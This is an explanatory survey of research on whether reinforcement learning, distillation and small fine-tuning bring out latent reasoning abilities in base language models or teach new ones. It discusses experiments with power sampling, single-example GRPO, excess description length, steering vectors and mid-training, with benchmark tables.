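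Lowering the temperature also makes likely choices more likely, but only one token at a time. Suppose a model can write only three responses: "ab" with probability 0.4, and "ba" and "bb" with probability 0.3 each. The most probable response is "ab", but the most probable first token is "b", at 0.6. Low-temperature sampling with α = 4 weights the first tokens "a" and "b" by 0.4^4 and 0.6^4, so it starts with "b" 84% of the time. Sampling from p^4 weights whole responses and picks "ab" 61% of the time. In a mathematics problem, "b" might be a tempting first step that leads to many mediocre solutions, and "a" a less obvious step that leads to one good solution.

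Nobody can calculate p^4 for every possible response, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistics. The software has the model write 192 tokens. It then picks a random point in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. It accepts the new version with probability

min[1, (p(new)^4 × q(old | new)) / (p(old)^4 × q(new | old))]

where q(new | old) is the probability of proposing the new version when starting from the old one. After ten such rewrites, the model writes the next 192 tokens. The whole procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

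The table gives the results in percentages. The GRPO models were trained on MATH problems. HumanEval is the set of 164 programming problems that OpenAI used to test Codex.

| Base model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| | Power sampling (p^4) | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
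| | GRPO training | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| | Power sampling (p^4) | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| | GRPO training | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

GRPO training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 29 points. Power sampling raised the base model's score by 25 points without training. Lowering the temperature alone raised it by 19, so the gain from power sampling reflects the weak baseline as much as the new method. Power sampling also kept the model's answers varied. With several attempts per problem, it solved more problems than the GRPO model, and with many attempts it matched the base model.

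This is some of the strongest evidence that a short GRPO run mostly makes a model produce its better answers more reliably. But Qwen2.5's training data very probably included MATH500 problems, and a method that favours high-probability text will also favour memorised solutions. The responses also averaged only 679 tokens, and Karan and Du didn't test AIME, so the result may not extend to the long reasoning traces of a model like R1. Still, a developer could run this test before release for much less than the cost of a training run.

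### Reinforcement learning partway through pretraining

Outsiders rarely know what data a Qwen model was pretrained on. For *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the data and could try reinforcement learning at any stage of pretraining. The model had 1 billion parameters and was trained on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics. The team saved copies of the model during pretraining and trained each copy in several ways, including reinforcement learning alone, fine-tuning on written solutions, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

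After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%. Before reinforcement learning, the team had tested the model with eight worked examples in its prompt to show it how to answer, so badly formatted answers are unlikely to explain the whole gap. From 10 billion tokens onward, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, although it used no written solutions.

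The earliest result depends on the random seed. Before 10 billion tokens, changing only the seed made some runs fail, and Bansal and colleagues report the successful ones. In a failed run at 4 billion tokens, pass@1 barely rose and pass@32 fell, even though the training reward looked almost the same as in a successful run. A developer who tried only one seed could easily have concluded that the model couldn't learn.

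Bansal and colleagues also disagree with Yue and colleagues about narrowing. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to a saved copy of a model, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose substantially. When they first fine-tuned it on written solutions, pass@32 rose, then fell slightly during reinforcement learning. They conclude that the earlier fine-tuning causes the narrowing. In their view, reinforcement learning normally makes a model find its own solutions to the training problems, but a model that has already seen solutions has little left to discover.

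But Yue and colleagues saw narrowing in raw base models too. Those models may effectively have been fine-tuned already. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba put questions and answers into Qwen2.5's pretraining data, which would have much the same effect. The number of attempts also matters. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts has a pass@32 of about 15%. If training raises its success rate to one in ten, pass@32 rises to 97%, although the model could already solve the problem. Bansal and colleagues stopped at k = 32, while many of the curves in the earlier study crossed later than that. The expansion they found may therefore include many solutions that the untrained model would have found in a few hundred attempts.

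Reinforcement learning alone did less well on the harder MATH problems, where it stayed behind the two-stage method. The team tried two remedies. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same 50 billion tokens started from a higher score but gained no more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the small model's pretraining made the gain much larger. The gain from reinforcement learning therefore depended more on the pretraining data than on the model's size.

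Copies of the model with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning also generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, on both GSM8K and MATH. Bansal and colleagues suggest using the earlier score to forecast whether training will work, since measuring it takes little compute. So even if some of the gain was new capability, the developer could have seen signs of it in advance. The evidence comes from one family of small models with similar pretraining data, so it doesn't show that the forecast works for models from different companies.

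### Combining skills the model already has

A model might know every step of a solution but never combine them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) study this with an artificial task in which a model predicts what transformations do to a string of letters. If f reverses a string and g doubles every letter, for example, a model might manage each one separately but fail at f(g(x)). The researchers report that reinforcement learning taught models to combine transformations they already knew, and argue that this counts as a new skill.

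Results from other experiments differ on when this works. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested models on chains of calculations in which each result feeds into the next. It reports that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chains of three to five parts if its earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part alone. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models usually failed to combine two mathematical skills that reinforcement learning had strengthened separately. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases.

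A model can also improve on longer chains without learning a new skill, by becoming more reliable at each step. If it gets each step right half the time, it completes a five-step chain about 3% of the time. At 90% per step, it completes the chain 59% of the time. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% of linked triples after training on linked pairs, compared with 40% after training on the original single problems. The gain is large and useful, but a model that solves 40% of linked triples after training only on single problems can clearly link problems already.

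In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tried to distinguish combining skills in new ways from solving longer problems. They used the Countdown game and drew each solution as a tree showing which numbers the model combined first. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, using tree shapes they hadn't met in training. The models learned balanced trees before lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes stayed difficult. Pass@k wouldn't show this, because it counts solved puzzles without recording how the model solved them.

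The base model already had the component skills, and in some of the experiments it also had a weak ability to combine them. It is therefore hard to call the finished skill simply present or absent before training. A developer who tests only the component skills would underestimate what training could produce, so tests before release need to include tasks that combine them.

### Problems the base model never solves

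*ProRL* (2025), from NVIDIA, argues that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve if training runs long enough. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, cite it as finding that the long run also needs careful control. Length alone isn't enough, since pass@256 kept falling in the longest run by Yue and colleagues.

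Under ordinary GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, so Cai and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to hard problems. In each of three rounds, they sampled the model 256 times on every training problem to find those it rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned it on solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, then ran GRPO on a set that in most rounds still included some problems the model could solve.

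They tested five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by half a point. The starting models had failed every attempt on 538 problems (counting a problem once for each model that failed it), and the trained models solved 226 of these. But the published totals imply that 38 problems went from solved to unsolved.

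This is good evidence that outsiders can use very few examples to extend what a model solves within a fixed number of attempts. But the teacher's solutions may have supplied the missing ideas, and Cai and colleagues didn't test a version trained only on those solutions, so this isn't evidence that reinforcement learning alone can do the same.

Some of the baselines are also suspiciously low. One of the five starting models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, already reasons at length, yet it scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7% with 256. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.7% with one attempt for a much smaller distilled model. The larger model was probably running out of tokens or giving answers the checking program couldn't read. It accounts for 161 of the 538 unsolved problems, so it may already have been able to solve some of the problems it "gained".

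### When is a rare ability latent?

No number of failures can prove that a model is unable to solve a problem. Cai and colleagues calculate that if a model fails 256 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.2%, with 95% confidence. After 1,024 failures, the limit is about 0.3%. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail all 256 attempts in about one case out of 13, but a GRPO group of 64 attempts has a 47% chance of including a success. Reinforcement learning could therefore teach a model to solve a problem that seemed impossible for it in a fairly thorough test.

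At the other extreme, calling everything with a non-zero probability "latent" would make the word useless. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so it could in principle write a proof of any theorem by chance. Suppose it solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts. At a tenth of a cent per attempt, each success costs about $100, plus the cost of recognising it. A test with 1,024 attempts would miss the ability 99% of the time, and fewer than one in 1,500 GRPO groups of 64 attempts would contain a success.

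Li and Liu (2026) propose a more practical boundary in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. They define a model's accessible support as everything it can produce within a realistic budget for sampling, searching and training. Training elicits a capability when it makes behaviour inside this set more reliable, and creates one when it brings new behaviour into the set. The training method doesn't determine which happens, because fine-tuning can create a capability if the examples contain something the model couldn't reach, and reinforcement learning can merely elicit one.

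They support this with a formula for reinforcement learning that includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the ideal case, training turns the starting probability p₀(y) of a response y into

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

where R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of success by e^10, or about 22,000. A success rate of one in 1,000 becomes 96%, and one in 100,000 becomes 18%. So a very large rise in pass@1 is compatible with pure elicitation. But the formula assumes that training takes every possible response into account. A real run learns only from the responses it samples, so it may never find the one in 100,000.

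Li and Liu distinguish such rare but complete solutions from those behind a "barrier", which require a long series of unlikely steps. More samples may not be enough to find the solutions behind a barrier. The model may need a search that saves promising partial work, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools that bring in outside information. Pass@k on complete answers is weak evidence of what a model could do with that kind of help.

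On this definition, a claim that an ability was latent has to specify the number of attempts allowed. Within a few hundred attempts, which a developer can easily run before release, the base Qwen models could solve most of the problems gained through short GRPO runs. The evidence is less clear for Mistral-Small-24B, because the version that Zeng and colleagues trained was still well ahead of its base model at 128 attempts. Their training run was short, so a developer who relied on 128 attempts would have underestimated the model.

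## How little training is enough, and what does it change?

Repeated sampling tests directly whether the starting model has an ability. Researchers have also studied how little training brings the ability out, because anything that a tiny amount of training could not have supplied must have come from the starting model. The amount can mean the number of examples, the number of trained parameters or the number of bits the model absorbs, and a run can be small by one measure and large by another.

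### One training problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B using one training problem. The model's score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems. Its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%.

One of the most effective training problems asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The last step is taking the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, although the dataset lists the answer as 12.8. The untrained model usually got every earlier step right. It answered 12.7 in 57.8% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%.

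Training supplied very little outside information. The rewards depended only on the model's own attempts and one stored answer. The model already gave that answer a probability of 6.3%, so learning that it was correct provided about 4 bits of information, which is too little to contain a method for solving competition problems.

But the run still took substantial computing. Each step used 128 copies of the problem with eight attempts at each, so the model attempted the sail problem about 1.9 million times in 1,860 steps. A system can learn a great deal from its own attempts. DeepMind's AlphaZero, given only the rules of chess, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. The sail problem offers far less to discover than chess, but the model kept improving after it had mastered its only problem. In a run on a geometry problem, accuracy on that problem approached 100% before step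 100, but the benchmark average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the reward keeps the model accurate while it explores more varied ways of answering.

Much of the gain came from giving answers in a readable form. Before training, the model put its answer in the required box on only 60% of MATH500 problems, and about 40% of its responses ended in repetition. When the team rewarded any readable answer, right or wrong, the score reached about 65%. Rewarding only the correct answer to the sail problem gave 72.8% in the same comparison. So a reward that ignored correctness produced about 29 of the 37 points gained, which fits the gains *Spurious Rewards* found with random rewards. The rest seem to depend on practising a multi-step solution, because training on the cube root alone gave only 65.4%.

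The team also tested the model without any training, by putting the sail problem and a solution the model had written itself in the prompt. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after reinforcement learning on the same problem. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning was therefore available to anyone who found a good prompt. This is much stronger evidence that the ability was latent than the small size of the training set is.

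Training on a single problem helps less when the model has less latent ability. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose only from 40.8% to 45.8%, though training on all 1,209 problems did no better, at 43.2%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem can improve reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several subjects works even better. As with LIMO's gain on GPQA, the model must already have had the scientific knowledge, though training may also have taught it to finish its answers properly, which helps in every subject.

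### A hundred parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures how much of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one can be closed by training only a small, randomly chosen set of parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the gap. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%, though that is still a tiny fraction of the parameters in a model with billions. The share of the gap closed rose with the number of trained parameters along a logistic (S-shaped) curve across tasks, model sizes and model families, and reasoning models followed the same pattern.

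A hundred parameters can store very little. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) estimates that language models hold about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 100 parameters hold 200 bits, enough for 25 characters of plain text. The estimate is for whole models and may not apply to a few parameters trained on their own. But even if every bit of a 32-bit parameter were useful, 100 parameters would hold only 400 characters. Almost everything the fine-tuned model used must have been in the other parameters.

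This still doesn't prove that the base model already had the finished ability. A programmer can make a program do something new by adding one short line that passes the output of one function to another, because the functions already contain the hard parts. A small update could similarly connect a model's existing skills, much as reinforcement learning taught Yuan and colleagues' models to combine string transformations they already knew.

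A small number of trained parameters is therefore better evidence that an ability takes little training to obtain than that it already worked in the original model. A developer worried about misuse may not care which is true, since outsiders can make the missing connection with little training. But it affects how the developer should test, because sampling the original model may never show a combination that training a few parameters would produce.

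### Counting the bits

The number of examples or parameters is a crude measure of how much a model learns. One example may be a single word and another a trace of 10,000 tokens, and either may be predictable to the model. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure in bits, excess description length (EDL), and explain it using two people sending messages.

Alice has a set of questions with answers, and Bob has only the questions. Both have identical copies of the starting model. Alice sends Bob the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, so its cost in bits is the model's loss on it. Each of them then trains their copy on that answer in exactly the same way, which keeps the copies identical. Alice sends the second answer using the updated model, and so on. Once training is finished, they measure how many bits per answer the final model needs for new questions of the same kind.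 Then

EDL = (total bits Alice sent) − n × (final model's average bits per new answer)

where n is the number of training examples. The first term counts each answer at its cost before the model had seen it. The second removes the part that stays unpredictable even after training. What remains is the information that the model absorbed from the answers and can use on new questions. If the answers are random, the model may memorise them, but it gets no better at predicting new ones, so EDL is about zero.

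Two imaginary models both start with a loss of 8 bits per answer and end at 1. For simplicity, each model's loss on new questions after n examples equals its loss on the next training answer. Model A improves at once, while model B needs several examples before it starts to improve.

| Examples (n) | A: loss after training | A: EDL | A: EDL per example | B: loss after training | B: EDL | B: EDL per example |
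|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6.0 | 8 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 4.0 | 7 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 2.7 | 4 | 11 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 2.0 | 1 | 23 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 1.0 | 1 | 23 | 2.9 |

With four examples, Alice needs 8 + 8 + 7 + 4 = 27 bits to send model B's answers. The final model would need 4 bits for four new answers, so the EDL is 27 − 4 = 23 bits. For model A, she needs 8 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 12 bits, so the EDL is 8 bits. Both models end up equally good, but B had to absorb almost three times as much information.

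Model A shows the pattern that Donoway and colleagues expect from elicitation. The total is small, and the amount per example falls from the start, because the first one or two examples show the model which of its abilities to use. Their example is the question "What is 2 + 2?", which someone could answer with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". A model that can already add needs only one example to show which kind of answer is wanted. Model B shows the pattern of teaching, in which the amount per example rises at first because the model can't make sense of the early examples until it has seen enough others.

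*Bits That Count* (2026) tests these patterns in real models, on tasks that include arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning. It reports that reaching similar performance takes orders of magnitude less information with elicitation than with teaching, and that a few bits from a single example can be enough to bring out much of what a model can do.

The most convincing test is an intervention described by Donoway and colleagues, in which a model first learned a related skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator, before they measured its EDL on the target task. The target task showed the teaching pattern without this preparation and the elicitation pattern with it, and the preparation reduced the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the researchers had taught the skill themselves, they knew whether the model had it before training on the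 target task, which is unknown in most other studies of latent ability.

s1's training set has only a thousand examples, but it looks larger when measured in bits. If the final model predicted each of the set's 4.7 million tokens just 0.1 bits better than the model did when that token first came up in training, the EDL would be 470,000 bits, over 100,000 times the size of the stored answer to the sail problem. Some of those bits would describe the teacher's writing style, but plenty could also describe methods.

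EDL depends on the learning rate and other training settings, and the theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. Learning an answer format can also make EDL per example fall early in a run, so a short trial of a task that needs teaching might look like elicitation. For this reason, Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

A developer also can't calculate EDL before training the model, because the calculation requires the final model's loss. The result applies to one dataset and one training method, so it doesn't show what a better dataset would do. Donoway and colleagues leave open whether early measurements can predict the highest performance that training could reach.

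### Right answers matter less than order

Some parts of a reasoning trace may matter more than others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged traces in different ways and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. They started with 4,618 correct traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Alibaba reasoning model. The table gives scores as percentages, and the average covers AIME 2024, MATH500 and two other mathematics tests.

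| Training traces | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 16.7 | 54.2 |
| Correct traces | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| All sentences with words like "wait" removed | 33.3 | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3 | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final solution kept | 13.3 | 49.5 |
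| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 10.0 | 44.5 |

Traces that all ended in wrong answers were nearly as useful for training as correct ones, which helps explain why s1K worked even though about half its solutions were wrong. But shuffling the steps removed most of the benefit. Li and colleagues conclude that the model learns the logical structure of long reasoning, and that the content of individual steps matters little.

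The digit experiment shows that training tolerates a lot of noise, but not that content is irrelevant. When 70% of digits are replaced at random, the right digit still appears 37% of the time (the 30% left alone, plus a tenth of the rest), while each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. A model that learned these frequencies exactly would still rate the right digit as the most likely. When every digit is random, that signal disappears, and the model loses its ability to calculate.

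Training on the shuffled traces also introduced a new problem. More than 92% of the resulting model's responses began with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. This shows that bad structure can harm a model, but it does not quite show that good structure is what a model gains from normal traces.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned several starting models on 17,000 R1 traces and compared the results with repeated sampling from the starting models. On OlympiadBench, the fine-tuned models' pass@1 was about the same as the starting models' pass@k for k between 2 and 16. So the starting models could match much of the gain from this fairly small distillation if given several attempts at each problem. But similar scores don't guarantee that the models solved the same problems.

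### Borrowing a few words

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) located the gain differently, by letting a base model write the solution with occasional tokens from its trained version. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer Alibaba model, on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning had raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. At each step, the software compared the two models' most likely next tokens. It used the trained model's token where they differed, at about 4% of positions, and the base model's everywhere else. This mixture scored 18.4%, which recovered about 90% of the gain.

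The opening word alone had a surprisingly large effect. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same was enough to raise its score to 13.2%. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points lowered the score to 4.5%. The trained model often used "Wait" too, but it had apparently learned where a pause would be useful, which a fixed rule can't copy.

The solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so replacing four percent of the tokens gave the base model about 250 hints per problem. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. Three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, but about five per solution changed a number. The base model could have received quite a lot of mathematics from the trained model this way. Zhang and colleagues accept that their results don't settle whether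 reinforcement learning creates reasoning that the base model could never produce.

They also tested power sampling, a training-free method that Karan and Du had found came close to GRPO on MATH500. On AIME, it did no better overall than always choosing the most likely token. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, so the method may have done poorly partly because it handles long solutions badly. Whatever the cause, a developer can't rely on power sampling to show what training would bring out on hard problems.

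### Steering the base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, gave the base model much narrower help. They used a sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in a reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to the model's internal activity.

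The base model then worked on problems by itself until its next token differed from the reasoning model's. At that point, the software identified the kind of step the reasoning model was taking and added the matching vector. The base model still chose its own words. The reasoning model could therefore supply only a choice among at most 15 kinds of step, which is less than 4 bits, and some information about how strongly to apply the vector.

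Steering the base models recovered an average of 76% of the gain that reinforcement learning had given four Open-Reasoner-Zero models on three mathematics tests. Those models were trained from raw Qwen2.5 bases, and steering was applied to only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For four models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, steering recovered an average of 11% of the gain. On MATH500, steering raised Qwen2.5-32B from 61% to 82% with guidance from the Open-Reasoner-Zero model, but only to 66% with guidance from the distilled one. Steering with random vectors made the base model worse, so the improvement depended on the particular directions used.

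Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation teaches it new ones. The first claim is a little strong for the larger models. In those with 7 and 32 billion parameters, steering recovered only about 50% to 60% of the gain on the two harder tests, and the average is high largely because it includes small models and grade-school problems. The second claim is based on Venhoff and colleagues not finding good steering vectors, which they admit could be a weakness of their method. The result also may not apply to s1 or LIMO, which used far fewer examples than DeepSeek's distilled models.

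### The shape of the weight changes

The weights themselves also show a difference between reinforcement learning and distillation. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, subtracted each table of weights before training from the same table after it. They then used singular value decomposition, which writes the difference ΔW as a sum of simple patterns:

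ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern is a column of numbers u multiplied by a row vᵀ, and the patterns are ordered by their strength σ, strongest first. The team kept only the first pattern in each table, scaled it up to match the size of the whole change, and added it to the base model. When the training was reinforcement learning, this "rank-1" update gave about 99% of the fully trained model's accuracy.

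The team describes this as recovering 99% of the gain, but its measure compares total accuracy, which includes what the base model already had. Zeng's run raised Qwen2.5-7B from 64.6% to 78.2% on MATH500. Recovering 99% of that final accuracy would still mean recovering about 95% of the gain. After supervised fine-tuning or distillation, one pattern was not enough, and the changes to the weights were 10 to 100 times larger.

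A rank-1 update to a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights takes 8,000 numbers to describe, instead of 16 million. A model with 7 billion parameters has a couple of hundred such tables, so the whole update contains more than a million numbers, far more than the hundred parameters of the elicitation experiments. The update's simple form suggests that reinforcement learning pushes the model consistently in one direction, which would fit a change in when the model uses abilities it already has. But that form doesn't limit the information in the update enough to rule out new abilities.

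Distillation seems to change how a model's reasoning unfolds over many sentences. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) compared base models with reasoning models, most of them distilled from R1. They found that the reasoning models' internal activity moved between distinct states in a more orderly way. Transplanting these patterns into base models improved their results on hard problems, so the base models could at least use them.

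*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a case in which reasoning training put an existing representation to a new use. The researchers found a direction in a base model's internal activity that caused backtracking when added to the reasoning model's activity, but not when added to the base model's own. They suggest that the direction represents some more general idea, which only the reasoning model had learned to use as a trigger for backtracking. A developer could therefore have found this component of backtracking before release, but testing it on the base model would not have revealed its later role.

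## Why do cheap methods work on some base models and not others?

A base model may have parts of a reasoning habit that it never uses, and some models have far more of these parts than others. That could explain why training on the LIMO examples worked for Qwen2.5 but not for Qwen1.5, and why reinforcement learning helped Qwen2.5-7B far more than Llama-3.1-8B. Several teams have tried to find out what earlier training must supply by adding one ingredient to a weak model, or building small models from scratch, and then checking whether cheap training worked.

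### Four habits in the Countdown game

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5-3B with Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta base model of about the same size. They trained both on Countdown with TinyZero's code, using PPO for 250 steps. Both started with similarly low scores. At about step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

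The team suspected that Llama lacked habits needed to search for a solution. They used GPT-4o-mini to count four such habits in the models' answers before reasoning training: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. Greater size only partly made up for the difference. Llama-3.1-70B showed more of the habits than the small Llama but still rarely backtracked.

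The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that the habits caused the gap. To test whether they did, the team first fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown solutions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet demonstrated chosen habits. After this "priming", reinforcement learning raised Llama's performance to Qwen's level or above. When the examples showed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking, while the other two became less common.

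Priming Llama with empty reasoning, or with meaningless filler the same length as the real solutions, left it at 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone don't explain the improvement. Priming with solutions that all ended in wrong answers worked as well as priming with correct ones. This is cleaner evidence that the final answers don't need to be correct than s1's training set, where only half were wrong. Llama seems to have lacked the habit of searching and to have learned it from 1,000 examples.

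Those examples were all Countdown puzzles, so Llama may have learned a procedure for one game. The team therefore continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of general mathematical text, chosen because it showed the four habits. Reinforcement learning then brought Llama to about Qwen's level, while the same amount of text without the habits helped little. Qwen2.5-32B had rewritten both sets of documents and been told to include the habits in one, so Llama may have learned partly from a larger Qwen model. Still, the dataset was less than twice the size of s1's. A developer who had tested Llama-3.2-3B with TinyZero before release would have seen a 30% score and no sign that a small dataset could double it.

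### Mid-training Llama

Countdown requires little knowledge. On school and competition mathematics, closing the gap between the same two models took far more data. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained both with GRPO on about 8,000 MATH problems. Qwen's answers gradually became longer and more accurate. Llama typically began with an answer box and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Llama improved only slightly, and its GSM8K score fell.

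The team then gave Llama 20 billion tokens of mid-training on different datasets and repeated the reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning brought large gains after mid-training on MegaMath-Web-Pro, a refined collection of mathematical web pages. The gains were marginal after mid-training on FineMath-4plus, another mathematical collection, and the repetition returned. Including long reasoning traces as a tenth of the mix helped further but made training unstable. The team stabilized it by changing the prompt and raising the length limit in stages.

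Ordinary tests can miss some of what mid-training contributes. In a longer run, Llama scored about the same after 70 billion tokens of mid-training as after 100 billion, but the 100-billion-token version improved more with reinforcement learning.

The team trained its final models on 220 billion tokens. In the version trained on long traces, this raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's MATH500 score from 7.4% to 25.8% before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, that version performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B. The team used more than 26,000 times as much text as Gandhi and colleagues used for Countdown, which fits the idea that habits take much less training than knowledge. But 30% of the text in the last stage came from datasets of long reasoning traces, so the result doesn't cleanly separate the effect of added knowledge from that of added habits.

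*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested mid-training on seven base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, using about 27 billion tokens each. It also tried reinforcement learning on four of the models without mid-training them first. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and IBM's Granite-3.3-8B stayed near zero on AIME, while NVIDIA's Nemotron-H made moderate progress, perhaps because its pretraining included more mathematics. The table shows percentages for the three models that stayed near zero without mid-training.

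| Base model | Test | Base | After mid-training | After mid-training and RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME 2024 | 0.1 | 16.5 | 20.4 |
| | MATH500 | 6.5 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | AIME 2024 | 0.5 | 37.2 | 40.4 |
| | MATH500 | 26.1 | 81.1 | 84.0 |
| Mistral-7B | AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 32.9 |
| | MATH500 | 1.7 | 70.7 | 84.4 |

Most of the AIME gain came from mid-training, and reinforcement learning added only 3 to 4 points. Some of the starting scores are probably too low, since OctoThinker measured 20.8% on MATH500 for Llama-3.1-8B with worked examples in the prompt. But the models without mid-training stayed near zero on AIME even after reinforcement learning, which usually fixes formatting, so their weakness there looks real. The mid-training mix also included reasoning traces, so it partly served the same purpose as s1's fine-tuning, on a far larger scale.

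Runwal and colleagues also compared the weights before and after each stage in two of the models. Mid-training changed more than 90% of the weights by at least 1%, while reinforcement learning changed only about 5% by that much. Reinforcement learning changed the same parts of the model in the same proportions with or without earlier mid-training, but it worked much better after mid-training. How much the weights change is therefore a poor guide to how much the model has improved.

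### Same score, different potential

Two models can have the same accuracy and still respond very differently to reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* shows this with an invented arithmetic in which made-up symbols stand for numbers. Some problems require finding the result of a series of operations, and others require finding the starting number from the result. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on solutions that worked forwards, solutions that worked backwards, or a mixture.

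All three versions then solved about 80% of short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forwards-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only version at about 50%, while the mixed version reached at least 95%. The mixed version had been using the two methods at random, and reinforcement learning trained it to match the method to the problem, which the other versions couldn't do because each had only one method. Before reinforcement learning, all three would have scored the same on a test with one attempt per problem. Allowing several attempts would probably have revealed the difference, because a model that picks a method at random will soon pick the right one.

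The pretraining data can also affect which style of solution a model uses after reinforcement learning. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on known mixtures of mathematical text, with solutions written in ordinary language or one of two styles of code. Reinforcement learning on grade-school problems quickly shifted nearly all the answers to one style. On the same data, a 150-million-parameter model ended up using simple code, while a 1-billion-parameter model ended up using ordinary language.

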